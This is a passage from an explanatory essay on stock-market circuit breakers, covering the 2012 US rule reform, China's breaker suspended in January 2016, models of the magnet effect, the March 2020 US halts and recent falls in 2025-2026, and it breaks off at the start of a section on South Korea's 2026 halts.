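Reform of the market-wide circuit breaker took longer. Within two weeks of the crash, Noll (2010), a Nasdaq executive, told a Senate committee that the breaker needed tighter thresholds and a broader index. The exchanges filed a proposal in September 2011, and the SEC approved it as a pilot on 31 May 2012. The SEC's approval order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; BATS Y-Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2012), gives the reasons for each change.

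The S&P 500 replaced the Dow because the exchanges considered it a better measure of a market-wide fall than an index of 30 companies. The Dow also weights companies by the price of one share, so a company with a $200 share counts ten times as much as one with a $20 share, even if the second company is larger. The main index futures follow the S&P 500, so using it also made it easier to coordinate halts between the stock and futures markets.

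The thresholds fell from 10%, 20% and 30% to 7%, 13% and 20%. The exchanges' main argument was that the extraordinary volatility of 6 May had not triggered a halt. The SEC expected the lower thresholds to cause more halts, but expected halts to remain rare. Since 1962, 13 declines had been large enough to reach the new first threshold, or about one every four years. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, would have kept the first threshold at 10%.

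Halts became shorter to make up for this. A first-level halt used to last an hour at most times of day, and a second-level halt up to two hours. Both now last 15 minutes, which the exchanges thought was long enough for traders with modern communications to assess a serious fall and submit orders. A halt that comes too early now does much less harm, which makes a lower threshold easier to justify.

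When thresholds were fixed in points each quarter, the percentage fall needed to trigger a halt rose during a long decline. If the Dow averaged 10,000 in the month before a quarter began, the first threshold was 1,000 points, or 10%. If the index then sank to 8,000 over several weeks, a halt required a further one-day fall of 12.5%. Daily recalculation keeps the percentage constant by measuring from the previous day's close. CME thought weekly recalculation would be enough.

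The cut-off for first-level halts moved from 2:30 p.m. to 3:25 p.m. The second level also gained a cut-off; under the old rule, a 20% fall from 2:00 p.m. onwards had closed the market for the day. The 7% threshold would have triggered a halt on 6 May, but only with the later first-level cut-off, because the crash began after 2:30. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its low, so it must have passed 7% around 2:45 p.m., and trading would have stopped until about 3:00. Shares sold for a penny during those minutes. The halt might well have prevented most of the trades that the exchanges later cancelled, though no one can know what would have happened when trading resumed.

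### Objections to the new rule

Several organisations, including CME and SIFMA, the main trade association for brokerage firms, disliked the 3:25 p.m. limit because it meant the market could fall by almost 20% in the last 35 minutes of the day without a halt. They proposed that a 13% fall during that time should close the market until the next morning. The exchanges replied that a 15-minute halt so late would disrupt the normal close, and that they could study other options during the pilot. The proposal also had a weakness, since in 1997 the prospect of an early close had seemed to hurry people into selling.

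CME and Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, also wanted the circuit breaker to apply outside normal trading hours. The SEC postponed the question, which has become more pressing now that exchanges plan overnight trading.

The objection most relevant to the reading itself concerned pauses in single shares. On the day it approved the new circuit breaker, the SEC also approved Limit Up-Limit Down, which replaced the single-share circuit breakers of 2010. Limit Up-Limit Down prevents trades at extreme prices, whereas the older mechanism reacted only after one had occurred. It pauses a share for five minutes if the market does not move back from the edge of the share's price band within 15 seconds.

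An index needs current prices, however, and a paused share does not produce any. The SEC (2011) had asked whether many simultaneous pauses would make the S&P 500 hard to calculate. Suppose shares making up 20% of the index pause after falling 5%, and the rest go on to fall 7%. The index then shows

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 7% = 6.6%

and trading continues. If the paused shares would also have fallen 7%, the market has really reached the threshold, but the index does not show it. CME warned that with shares pausing and reopening at different times, people would struggle to tell what the index was truly worth.

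SIFMA suggested a second trigger to deal with this. It would halt the whole market if at least 25 stocks in the S&P 500 were paused or stuck at their lower limit, and those stocks made up 10% of the index by weight. This trigger would respond more directly to a breakdown in trading than one based on falling prices, and it would still rely on published facts. But someone would have to choose two more thresholds, with no experience of Limit Up-Limit Down to guide the choice.

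The exchanges called the idea premature. The SEC asked for further comments, including how much complexity the idea would add and how often it might halt trading needlessly. It approved the circuit breaker with the index as its only trigger.

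## China, January 2016: a rule suspended in its first week

China's first market-wide circuit breaker took effect on 1 January 2016 and closed the share market early on two of its first four trading days. The index had fallen far enough to trigger the breaker on both days, but the regulator then suspended the rule. One reason the regulator gave was that traders had sold faster as each halt approached.

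### Two thresholds close together

Chinese share prices fell sharply in 2015. That September the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges and the China Financial Futures Exchange asked the public to comment on a draft circuit breaker rule, and in December they issued the final version. A large enough rise or fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in the two cities, would trigger it.

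| Move in the CSI 300 from previous close | Before 14:45 | From 14:45 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Halt of 15 minutes | Market closes for the day |
| 7% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Once the index had fallen 5%, a further drop of only 2.1% from that level would close the market. Under the United States rule, an index already down 7% has to drop a further 14% from that level before the market closes for the day.

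The exchanges received 4,861 comments before the rule took effect, according to their statement in Mondo Visione's *Shanghai Stock Exchange, Shenzhen Stock Exchange, China Financial Futures Exchange Issue Rules* (2015). Some investors warned that such low thresholds would trigger halts often, and that the second halt might come straight after the first. They suggested thresholds of 6% and 8%, a wider gap between the two, or a single threshold.

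The exchanges answered that they had little choice over the thresholds. Chinese rules already stopped most single shares from moving more than 10% in a day, so a threshold close to 10% would have required nearly every share in the index to reach its own limit. They chose 5% and 7% after studying 11 years of price data. The most common complaint was that a 30-minute halt was too long, so they cut it to 15 minutes.

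### Two early closes

Chinese shares trade from 9:30 to 11:30 and from 13:00 to 15:00. On Monday 4 January, the CSI 300 was down about 4% for most of the morning. It reached the first threshold at 13:12, and trading stopped until 13:27, according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016), a notice from the Hong Kong exchange to investors who traded Shanghai shares through it. The market closed for the day at 13:33, according to a second HKEX notice.

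Gao Ting, an analyst at the bank UBS, examined those last six minutes in a note carried by the financial news site cnyes (2016). About 16.5 billion yuan of shares in the index were traded, or 11% of the day's total. The trading rate per minute was nearly three times that of the rest of the day. Some of the trading may have come from orders that built up during the halt, but Gao thought the fear of being unable to sell had made investors hurry.

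On Thursday 7 January the index opened 1.66% down at 3,481.15, its highest point of the day. These figures imply a previous close near 3,540 and thresholds near 3,363 and 3,292. The index reached the first threshold at 9:42. According to HKEX notices, the halt ended at 9:57 and the market closed for the day at 9:58. Investors had been able to trade for about a quarter of an hour.

Both times trading stopped that Thursday, the index had already fallen past the threshold. The Shanghai exchange put the falls at 5.38% and 7.21%, Tang (2016) reported in the newspaper Wen Hui Bao. The exchange explained that it took time to compute the index from two markets, send out the value and halt the shares. It said the last trades went through at 9:43:02 and 9:59:09.

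This delay could have caused a dispute over the reading if the index had risen back above a threshold in the meantime. Instead, the index kept falling, which made it clearer that the market had fallen far enough to trigger a halt.

### Complaints about the rule

Langer (2016) reported several complaints about the rule in *Kina lemper på handels restriktioner for aktier*. An analyst in Beijing said that a 15-minute break left the market without buyers because everybody tried to sell before it began. A trader in Shanghai said that people who sold before the break were speeding up the decline. One strategist wanted a threshold of 10%. Chen Gang, whose fund had sold all its holdings that morning, wanted the break extended to half an hour, the length the exchanges had dropped after the consultation.

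These are all disputes over the rule, as is an objection from the consultation that the CSI 300 neglects smaller companies. On 4 January, the Shanghai Composite, a broader index of shares listed in Shanghai, was down 6.86% at the close, so a rule with the same thresholds but based on that index would have kept the market open at least a little longer. On 7 January it would have made little difference, because the Shanghai Composite was down 7.32% and the main Shenzhen index 8.35%.

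The China Securities Regulatory Commission at first defended the rule. On 5 January its spokesman, Deng Ge, said that the halt had given investors some time to cool off and that the market needed time to adapt, according to Science and Technology Daily (2016).

Two days later the commission suspended the circuit breaker. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported that Deng still denied it was the main cause of the fall, but said that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". In the longer statement that Langer reproduced, the commission acknowledged a magnet effect (a rush to sell before a halt), which the SEC's staff had looked for in 1997.

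The suspension began on 8 January, according to the Shanghai exchange's announcement, *Notice Of Suspending Implementation Of Circuit Breaker Mechanism For Index* (Mondo Visione, 2016). The Shanghai Composite rose 1.97% that day (*Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, Shine, 2016), which might seem to confirm that the rule had been the problem.

But the recovery may owe as much to another measure the commission announced on 7 January as to the suspension. A six-month ban on share sales by companies' largest shareholders was about to expire, and investors feared heavy selling. Under the new rule, these shareholders could sell at most 1% of a company's shares on the exchanges in any three months.

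The halts took effect without a decision by any official, but keeping the rule in force was still up to the commission, which had approved it and could withdraw it overnight.

### Why people sell before a halt

The magnet effect can reinforce itself, because each early sale lowers the index and brings the halt nearer for everybody else. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models this early trading formally. In the model, some traders have to trade for reasons such as a need for cash, but can choose when. The possibility of a halt makes them trade earlier than they otherwise would, when fewer people are ready to take the other side. Prices may then swing more than they would without the circuit breaker.

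A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

- The index closed yesterday at 100 and now stands at 96. At 95 the market closes for the day.
- Ten funds each have two blocks of shares to sell within the next two hours.
- Each block lowers the index by 0.06 points, and all blocks sold in the same hour get the same price. By the next hour new buyers have arrived and the index has recovered.

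If each fund sells one block an hour, the index falls by 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 points to 95.4, recovers to 96, and falls to 95.4 again. The funds sell everything and the market stays open.

Now suppose a fund worries about a halt. If it alone sells both its blocks in the first hour, it lowers that hour's price by 0.06 points and so loses 0.12 points across the two blocks. If holding an unsold block overnight would cost it 2 points, selling early is worthwhile if it thinks the chance of a halt is above 0.12 / 2, or 6%. But if all ten funds reason like this, they try to sell 20 blocks in the first hour. The seventeenth sale takes the index below 95, and trading stops with three blocks unsold. This happens even though the funds have no more to sell than before and no bad news has arrived.

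Each fund was right to hurry if it expected the others to, as depositors are in a bank run. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) draw this comparison for share markets in *Circuit breakers and market runs*. They describe circuit breakers as the standard tool for containing such runs, but in the example the circuit breaker starts one.

The result depends heavily on the index's starting level and the length of the halt. If the index stood at 98 instead of 96, the same rush would take it only to 96.8. If trading stopped for just 15 minutes, a fund could sell its second block afterwards and would have little reason to hurry.

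Subrahmanyam also modeled a halt that covers both a main market and a smaller one. In his model, traders move from the main market to the smaller one, so prices vary less in the main market and more in the smaller one. A regulator watching only the main market could therefore miss some of the disturbance.

### When the pessimists set the price

A second model, from Chen, Petukhov and Wang's *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2017), does not require anyone to be short of cash. Two groups of investors disagree about how fast companies' payouts will grow, and neither learns from the other. One group has correct beliefs, while the other becomes more pessimistic after bad news and more optimistic after good news. They trade a safe bond and a single share that represents the whole market. If the share price falls by a set percentage from its opening level, share trading stops for the rest of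 the period, which can be thought of as a day.

Both groups judge their final wealth by its logarithm, which is minus infinity at zero, so neither will accept any chance of losing everything. During normal trading, the more optimistic group can borrow to buy shares because it can sell some whenever the price drops. Once trading stops it can't sell, and a large enough loss could leave it with nothing, so it must hold no shares bought with borrowed money by then.

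Without a circuit breaker, the price in the model is an average of what the share would be worth under each group's beliefs, weighted by the groups' wealth. Suppose it opened at 100 and the market closes at 95. After some bad news the optimists value it at 99 and the pessimists at 95, and the optimists own 80% of all wealth. The price without a circuit breaker would be

0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 95 = 98.2

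With a circuit breaker, the optimists have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money, and the pessimists will buy them only at 95. The market closes after a 5% fall, on news that would have lowered the price by 1.8% without the breaker. The optimists start selling before the market closes, so the price slides towards 95 instead of jumping there.

The example also explains why, to the researchers' surprise, the circuit breaker makes prices more volatile when the pessimists own less of the wealth. If they had half the wealth, the ordinary price would be 97, and the circuit breaker would lower it by only 2 points instead of 3.2.

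Chen and his co-authors also found some benefit in their circuit breaker, which makes very large gaps between a day's highest and lowest prices less likely because trading stops before the price can fall further. But it makes medium-sized gaps more likely and lowers prices throughout the day.

Their model leaves out most of the concerns in the 1988 Brady Report, such as jammed order systems and firms that cannot tell who is solvent. It can show the harm a halt does, but not whether the benefits in a real crisis would outweigh it. The researchers present the model as a starting point to which others can add such problems.

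The Chinese exchanges chose their thresholds using 11 years of prices from before the circuit breaker was introduced. If a circuit breaker changes how people trade, those prices will understate how often it halts trading.

Another model, in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, also produces a magnet effect, but a weaker one when the halt depends on volatility instead of the price level. Regulators would have to make more choices in advance for a volatility rule, including how many minutes of trading to measure. After that, a computer could still calculate the volatility.

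Officials could also weaken the effect by keeping the threshold secret or by deciding on the day whether to halt trading. Traders could then no longer calculate how close a halt was, so they would not know when to sell ahead of it. But officials would face arguments about whether they had been right to act, most of which an exact, published threshold prevents.

### Looking for the effect in prices

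Prices on the two days in China look much as these models would suggest. Before the first halt on 7 January, the CSI 300 fell by just under 0.3 percentage points a minute. After trading resumed, it fell three times as fast, by about 0.85 points a minute, until the market closed.

This doesn't prove that the threshold was the cause. Bad news can make a fall accelerate, and sell orders may have piled up during the halt. Many Chinese funds had also agreed with their investors to sell everything once losses reached a certain level, and Chen Gang said his fund had been forced to do so. Those sales would have come with or without a circuit breaker. The 10% limit on single shares could also leave investors unable to sell even while the market was open, and nearly 2,000 shares were at that limit by the close on 7 January.

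To separate these causes, researchers would need equally steep falls with no prospect of a halt, and there have been few. According to an overview by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, halts are so rare that academics have mostly built theoretical models.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, examined price discovery, volatility and traders' behaviour on 4 and 7 January, including effects between China's A shares and B shares, two classes of share that trade separately. They judged the halts unfavourably. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) added an empirical analysis in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, the published version of the 2017 paper. They report that the analysis supports their model, in which volatility and trading activity both rise steeply near the threshold.

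The European Securities and Markets Authority reached a more favorable conclusion about halts in single securities. It studied halts triggered between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments, according to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week*. Prices were significantly less volatile after a halt, although the gap between buying and selling prices widened. This is evidence that short halts can calm trading, but it doesn't address the magnet effect, which concerns the minutes before a halt. Investors also have less reason to panic when a single share is halted for a few minutes, because they can still sell others.

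### Ten per cent or seven

The Chinese halts soon affected the debate in the United States. In July 2016 a subcommittee of the SEC's Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee recommended raising the first threshold from 7% to about 10%. It cited evidence from abroad that a circuit breaker "often acts as a magnet rather than a cushion" and said that selling in China had intensified as markets neared 7%.

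China's 7% threshold most resembled the American one at 20%, which also ends trading for the day. Traders who miss their chance before a 7% halt in the United States can try again 15 minutes later, whereas in China they had to wait until the next day.

The trading firm Virtu supported a wider threshold when the committee met in August. The Managed Funds Association, a trade group for hedge funds, also supported one in its letter *Recommendations on Issues of Market Quality* (2016), because it feared that 7% could add to selling pressure. Chester Spatt, an economist on the committee, liked the idea of a wider threshold but saw no compelling evidence for 10% over 7%. According to the SEC's transcript (2016), he said there was "a lot of fighting the last war in this" and that one or two episodes were not really data. He wondered whether the threshold should be wider still.

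In November the full committee unanimously approved the recommendation on circuit breakers, according to the SEC's *Minutes of November 29, 2016 Meeting* (2016). The exchanges still kept the 7% threshold, and the S&P 500 fell that far four times in March 2020.

The MWCB Working Group used those four days to answer the subcommittee. If the thresholds attracted prices, it reasoned, the index should have settled near one of them. It compared the day's lowest points:

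| Date in 2020 | Lowest point of the S&P 500 | Distance from the 13% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | −8.01% | 4.99 points |
| 12 March | −9.58% | 3.42 points |
| 16 March | −12.18% | 0.82 points |
| 18 March | −9.83% | 3.17 points |

The lows do not cluster at 7% or 13%. The group concluded that the available evidence did not support a magnet effect at either level and that the first threshold should stay where it was. The only member who had also sat on the 2016 subcommittee agreed.

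This is the wrong test for the 7% threshold, however. A magnet effect would speed up selling before the halt. After the halt, the 7% threshold can't stop trading again that day, so traders have no reason to hurry towards it or stay near it. The index's loss could reach 9.58% whether or not people had rushed to sell when it was down 6%.

The lows are more informative about the 13% threshold, which the index had not yet reached when trading resumed. On 16 March it came within one percentage point of that threshold and then rose again, as the Dow had done in 1997 after coming within seven points of a halt. On the other three days the index did not get close enough for a strong test.

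The minutes before the halts also provide little information, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after heavy selling overnight. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after 9:30, before most of its shares had started trading.

Only the 18 March decline approached the threshold over an extended period, starting around 10:45 a.m. and reaching 7% just before 1 p.m. The working group described it as gradual. For most groups of securities, the number of shares on offer at the best prices between 12:50 and 12:55 was similar to that in January 2020, before the crisis. If traders had been rushing to sell, buyers would probably have become scarcer. This is better evidence against a magnet effect than the lows are, but it comes from a single day, and traders had already seen the market reopen after three halts in the previous nine days.

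The group also noted that the index had fallen at least 6% on only five days since Limit Up-Limit Down was introduced. The fall stopped at 6.07% on 11 March and reached 7% on the other four days. That could be a magnet effect or very bad news. If each day had only a 60% chance of reaching 7%, and the days were independent, at least four of the five would reach it about a third of the time. But the days were not independent, since all five came within an eight-day stretch of the same crisis. Spatt's objection to drawing lessons from China applies here too.

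The best evidence for a magnet effect comes from thresholds that would end trading for the day. In 1997 the SEC's staff found stronger signs of it before the 550-point halt than before the 350-point one, and in China the index fell fastest on its way to 7%. The theory also predicts this, because being stuck overnight is much worse than waiting 15 minutes. In the United States only a 20% fall now closes the market early, and the working group had too little data to draw a conclusion about a magnet effect there. The index has never come near that threshold since it took effect.

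## The four United States halts of March 2020

For almost eight years after the SEC approved the present thresholds, the S&P 500 never fell far enough in a day to reach one. Then, as COVID-19 spread, it fell 7% on four days between 9 and 18 March 2020, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. Almost everything known about how the rule works in practice comes from those four halts.

### Four halts in eight trading days

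The MWCB Working Group gives the times to the second:

| Date in 2020 | Trading halted | Reopening began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| Monday 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12% |
| Wednesday 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

Prices had been unstable since late February. Over the weekend before the first halt, COVID-19 deaths rose in Italy, and Saudi Arabia announced that it would pump more oil, which sent the price of Brent crude down by as much as 30%. S&P 500 futures fell 5% overnight, the most that CME then allowed. After Monday's halt, the index recovered until it was down 5.5%, but it fell again before the close.

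The second halt came after global health authorities declared a pandemic. Futures again reached their limit overnight, and the index fell further in the hours after trading resumed. The next day it rose 9.3%.

On Sunday 15 March the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero. Futures still hit their limit for a third time, and on Monday the index reached the threshold one second after the opening. It recovered during the day, then dropped again in the last 35 minutes, after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August. In 2012, CME and SIFMA had warned about this period of the trading day. The index closed 12% down, and even a 13% fall would not have halted trading so late in the day.

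Only the fourth halt came in the middle of the day. The index had gained 6% on Tuesday, when the Federal Reserve announced a new lending facility and the government backed direct payments to individuals. On Wednesday it fell for two hours before reaching the threshold, fell further after trading resumed, and then rallied.

### An index that lagged behind the market

On 9 March the market had lost 7% well before the S&P 500 index showed it. Connault compared the index with SPY, a fund that tracks it and trades like a share, including before the official opening. SPY was down 7% by about 9:10. The index was down only 3.6% at 9:30:01 and 5.6% two seconds later, and it took another four minutes to reach a 7% fall.

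The delay came from shares that had not yet traded. The index uses a share's previous closing price until its first qualifying trade of the day. Nasdaq opens trading electronically, and all 135 of its companies in the S&P 500 had traded within two seconds. The New York Stock Exchange's opening is partly manual, and only 200 of its 369 companies in the index had traded by 9:30:03. The restaurant company Yum! Brands had its first qualifying trade at 9:51:33, after the halt.

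If none of the remaining shares has traded, the fall that the index shows is

Published fall = weight of the shares that have traded × their average fall

Suppose shares making up 80% of the index have traded and are down 7.5%. The index shows a fall of 6%, and trading continues, even if the other shares would also open 7.5% lower.

Connault estimates that an index based on current prices would have halted trading at 9:30:01. Someone who bought shares at 9:32 might therefore complain that the market had already fallen far enough to trigger a halt. That would be a dispute over the rule itself, because S&P's published method uses old prices.

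In a general decline, old prices delay a halt rather than trigger it early. On 16 March, the vast majority of S&P 500 companies had not completed the opening auction on their listing exchange before the halt. Shares that had not traded anywhere counted as unchanged in the index, so the others must have fallen by more than 7% on average.

### What happened during the halts

The halts reached all of the more than 9,000 securities they were meant to stop, along with about 900,000 series of options. A small number of trades still went through shortly afterward. The exchanges cancelled about 5,000 late options trades, roughly 4,800 of them on Nasdaq's markets, and about 4,400 futures contracts traded during CME's delay. Connault also found a trade of 100 eBay shares on another exchange more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq, where eBay is listed, had halted trading.

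Exchanges keep accepting orders during a halt but do not match them, so bids can rise above offers, which would normally lead to an immediate trade. Just before the reopening on 9 March, the highest bid on Nasdaq for QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, was $205, while the lowest offer was $187. At a price of about $193, buyers wanted about 25,000 shares and sellers offered about the same number. A reopening auction matches such orders at a single price.

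New orders on Nasdaq jumped at 9:44:13, when the exchange first published the imbalance between buyers and sellers. The Brady Report suggested in 1988 that publishing imbalances might draw in bargain hunters. Connault's count does not show whether the new orders were to buy or to sell, but traders were clearly watching. They needed the exchanges' own data feeds to do so, because the shared public feed carried almost no updates during the halt.

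Computers don't need 15 minutes for this, but it is harder to tell whether people do. Connault saw many orders disappear at once while nothing else was happening in the market, which suggests that people had stepped in, though he thought traders were in the best position to judge.

### What the working group measured

In September 2020, the SEC asked the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator to study the halts. They formed a working group with six outside advisers, who came from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu. The members and advisers knew the system extremely well, but they were not independent of it, because the exchanges had written the rule they were assessing and the advisers' firms had traded under it.

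The group compared the four halt days with January 2020, which was calm, and with the other days from 24 February to 1 May 2020, which it called the High-Volatility Period.

| Measure | Result on the halt days |
|---|---|
| Trading in SPY before 9:30 a.m. | Volume about five to nine times January's; prices ranged over 4.5% to 10%, against 0.66% in January |
| Speed of reopening | Every S&P 500 share open within 15 minutes of the end of the halt |
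| Size of auctions | Reopening auctions somewhat smaller than normal openings; on the three mornings, opening and reopening auctions together about as large as January's openings |
| Shares on offer at the best prices | Generally fewer early in the morning, when many shares had not opened |
| Quote volatility | Generally higher than in both other periods, but lower soon after trading resumed |
| Single-share pauses after reopening | More for rising prices than for falling ones, except on 18 March |

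Taken together, the auctions did not shrink relative to January, as they should have if the halts had frightened buyers away. But January is a low standard, since SPY figures suggest that people wanted to trade far more in March. The reopening auctions also depended more on a few firms, as the five largest participants from January had a bigger share of them than of the opening auctions in almost every group of securities.

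Quote volatility is the group's most direct measure of whether the market calmed down. It tracks how far the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moves from one second to the next. The group concluded that this volatility settled at levels similar to January 2020, but its detailed analysis supports this only for exchange-traded products such as SPY. For other shares, volatility settled near its level in the High-Volatility Period.

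In 2012, CME worried that pauses in many individual shares would distort the index. The March 2020 halts did not test this, because only three S&P 500 shares had paused before the halt on 9 March, one before the halt on 18 March, and none before the other two.

### Whether the halts calmed the market

The group concluded that the halts "appear to have had the intended effect of calming volatility". In the order that made the rule permanent, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the SEC called the evidence on volatility inconclusive but agreed that the halts did not appear to have harmed the market.

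Three of the halts came so early in the day that there was little or no trading beforehand to compare with. Share prices also usually move most just after the opening and then settle, a pattern for which the SEC cited 1985 research on New York trading by Wood, McInish and Ord. A fall in volatility between 9:35 and 10:30 may therefore be part of this usual pattern rather than an effect of the halt. In some shares volatility rose after the halt, and the SEC could not tell whether the halt caused that either.

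Comparing volatility before and after a halt can be misleading, because volatility may also fall on a morning without one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on a turbulent morning with no halt, the typical quote moves by 10 units a second just after the opening and by 4 units a second an hour later, a drop of 60%. On a morning with a halt, it moves by 12 units a second before the halt and 5 afterwards, a drop of 58%.

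Researchers would need to compare the halt days with many equally bad days on which trading continued. The nearest case was 11 March, when the fall did not reach 7%, but one day is not enough. The SEC acknowledged that the problem is hard to avoid, because halts are rare and happen only when markets are already volatile.

The same difficulty affects *Circuit breakers and market quality* (2022), a study by the World Federation of Exchanges. The federation is the global industry group for exchanges and clearing houses, so it represents the businesses that run circuit breakers. The study used detailed trade and quote data from the March halts and found that returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. It also found that traders traded less aggressively just before the halts, which is evidence against a magnet effect.

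A comparison of companies at the bottom of the S&P 500 with those just outside it showed no significant difference. This comparison tests whether index membership mattered, but it cannot measure the effect of the halts because trading in both groups stopped at the same time.

But they also found that firms that supply liquidity were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single share. Stopping all trading at once may have caused this difference, but it could also be because market-wide halts happen on much worse days.

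The evidence that the halts did little damage is better than the evidence that they helped. Anyone can check that shares reopened promptly and that the auctions attracted orders, but showing that the halts calmed the market would require comparing it with how it would have behaved without them, which nobody has been able to do.

### Halting after one second

The halt of 16 March seems especially hard to defend, because it came one second after the opening bell, when traders had just had a weekend to absorb the news.

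Some people inside the industry had similar doubts. A task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms had begun meeting in late 2019 to review the circuit breaker, before anyone expected to use it. After the halt on 9 March, several members questioned whether it made sense to stop trading so early. The task force considered three changes:

- The circuit breaker could start at a later time, such as 9:45.
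- The exchanges could treat a 7% fall in futures before the opening as if the first threshold had already been reached, and halt trading only at 13%.
- The first threshold could be higher for the first 15 minutes or so.

Each change would have prevented some early halts, but each had a drawback. With a 9:45 start, a collapse caused by news at 9:31 would have continued for 14 minutes without a halt, at what is often the most volatile time of day. A higher threshold would weaken protection during the same period. The futures could not have served as a guide in March 2020 because they were stuck at their 5% limit, and traders could not see from them whether the market was heading for 7%. CME widened that overnight limit to 7% in October 2020, at the task force's suggestion.

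The task force decided to keep the rule unchanged. As the halts continued, its members had come to value a rule that traders knew and found simple. They saw no harm serious enough to justify replacing it with something more complicated and untested.

There is some evidence that familiarity with the halts helped. Firms trading on their own account generally took a larger part in the reopening auctions with each of the first three halts, and S&P 500 shares reopened fastest after the fourth. But the fourth halt was also easier to recover from, because all the shares had already been trading that day. Familiarity alone is also a weak argument for a rule, since it would support any rule that has been around long enough, including the 350-point threshold of 1997.

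An early halt also means that the same threshold can't pause trading again that day. After trading resumed on 16 March, the next possible halt was at a 13% fall, and the index came within a percentage point of that without another pause. The first halt, triggered by weekend news, might have been more useful later in the day.

The task force preferred a rule that is sometimes badly timed to one with more conditions. The three alternatives it considered would also have been automatic, but two of them would have added a second threshold or a second measure to check.

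### Whether to close the markets altogether

March 2020 also raised the question of whether markets should close for longer than a circuit breaker allows. The law firm Shearman & Sterling (2020) set out who could order this. The SEC can suspend all share trading for up to 90 days if it believes the public interest and investor protection require it. It must notify the President, who can overrule the decision. Exchanges can also choose to close, normally in coordination with the SEC.

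United States stock exchanges have rarely closed in a crisis. They closed for four days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and for two days because of Hurricane Sandy, both times for physical reasons. In March 2020 the reason would have been falling prices or the pandemic. Stacey Cunningham, president of the New York Stock Exchange, wrote that markets "should remain open and accessible to investors", and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin also wanted them open. The exchange closed its trading floor from 23 March because of the virus, but share trading continued.

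The legal test for a long closure is what the public interest requires, which officials cannot determine from an index value. If they had closed the markets, investors could have argued for years about whether they were right. By contrast, a 20% fall would have closed the market for the rest of the day without a decision by Cunningham or Mnuchin.

### Permanent approval and later falls

In July 2021 the New York Stock Exchange asked the SEC to make the rule permanent. The SEC hesitated because the proposal included no continuing review of the design and did not require the exchange to take part in tests. The exchange added both, and the SEC approved the proposal on 16 March 2022.

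The SEC received no comments on the proposal, although CME, SIFMA and others had objected to several parts of the same rule in 2012. The halts may have persuaded them, or they may have seen little chance of changing a rule that had been in use for so long.

The index has since come within about one percentage point of a halt. On Friday 4 April 2025 it fell as much as 5.97%, BNN Bloomberg reported, after President Trump announced steep tariffs and China responded with its own. The index lost 10% over two days without triggering a halt.

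On 5 November 2026 the S&P 500 fell 4.36% to close at 7,353.73, its largest one-day fall since 4 April 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ* (2026). The close was still about 203 points above the day's first circuit-breaker threshold.

On 20 November 2026, investors sold shares in companies connected with artificial intelligence. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 closed 3.7% lower and finished the week down 8.6%. By then it was more than 10% below its October high. The index fell as low as 6,882.66 that day, about 4.1% below its previous close of 7,175.83, according to finanzen.net's *NYSE-Handel S&P 500 beendet den Freitagshandel weit im Minus* (2026). A halt would have required a fall to roughly 6,673.5.

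The index gained 5.34% the following Monday, CoinGape reported. The four halts of March 2020 appear to have been the only ones under the present rule as of 3 December 2026, when, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 12/3/2026* (2026), the index closed at 7,405.98.

### Falls outside the regular session

In March 2020, some trading already took place outside the circuit breaker's hours. At 9:10 on 9 March, people were trading SPY in a market that had fallen 7%, but the rule could not halt trading until 9:30. If exchanges open for most of the night, as Cboe plans to do, far more trading could take place outside those hours.

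Changing the hours in the rule would not be enough to close the overnight gap. S&P publishes the official index in real time only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:20 p.m., and trades before the opening do not count towards it. Old prices would also badly distort an overnight index. If shares making up 30% of the index fell 10% overnight and the rest did not trade, the index would show a 3% fall.

Futures trade heavily at night and would give a more current value. However, their overnight limit is now 7%, so they could show that the market had reached the first threshold but not that it had fallen 13% or 20%. CME would have to loosen its limits before a circuit breaker could use futures for all three levels.

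## South Korea in 2026: repeated halts and a dispute over the rules

The current United States rule has halted trading on four days since the SEC approved it in 2012. A similar rule in South Korea halted trading on eleven days between March and November 2026, after six halts in all earlier years. Koreans argued for months about their market safeguards, mostly about a milder one called the sidecar. It suspends only computer-driven orders, and by 25 November it had taken effect 62 times on the main share market.

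### How a halt works in Korea

The Korea Exchange runs two share markets, and each has its own index and circuit breaker. The KOSPI index covers the larger market and the KOSDAQ the smaller one. The thresholds for the KOSPI appear in NewsTomato's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동* (2026):

| Level | Fall from previous close, held for one minute | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | Halt of 20 minutes |
| 2 | 15% | Halt of 20 minutes |
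| 3 | 20% | Market closes for the day |

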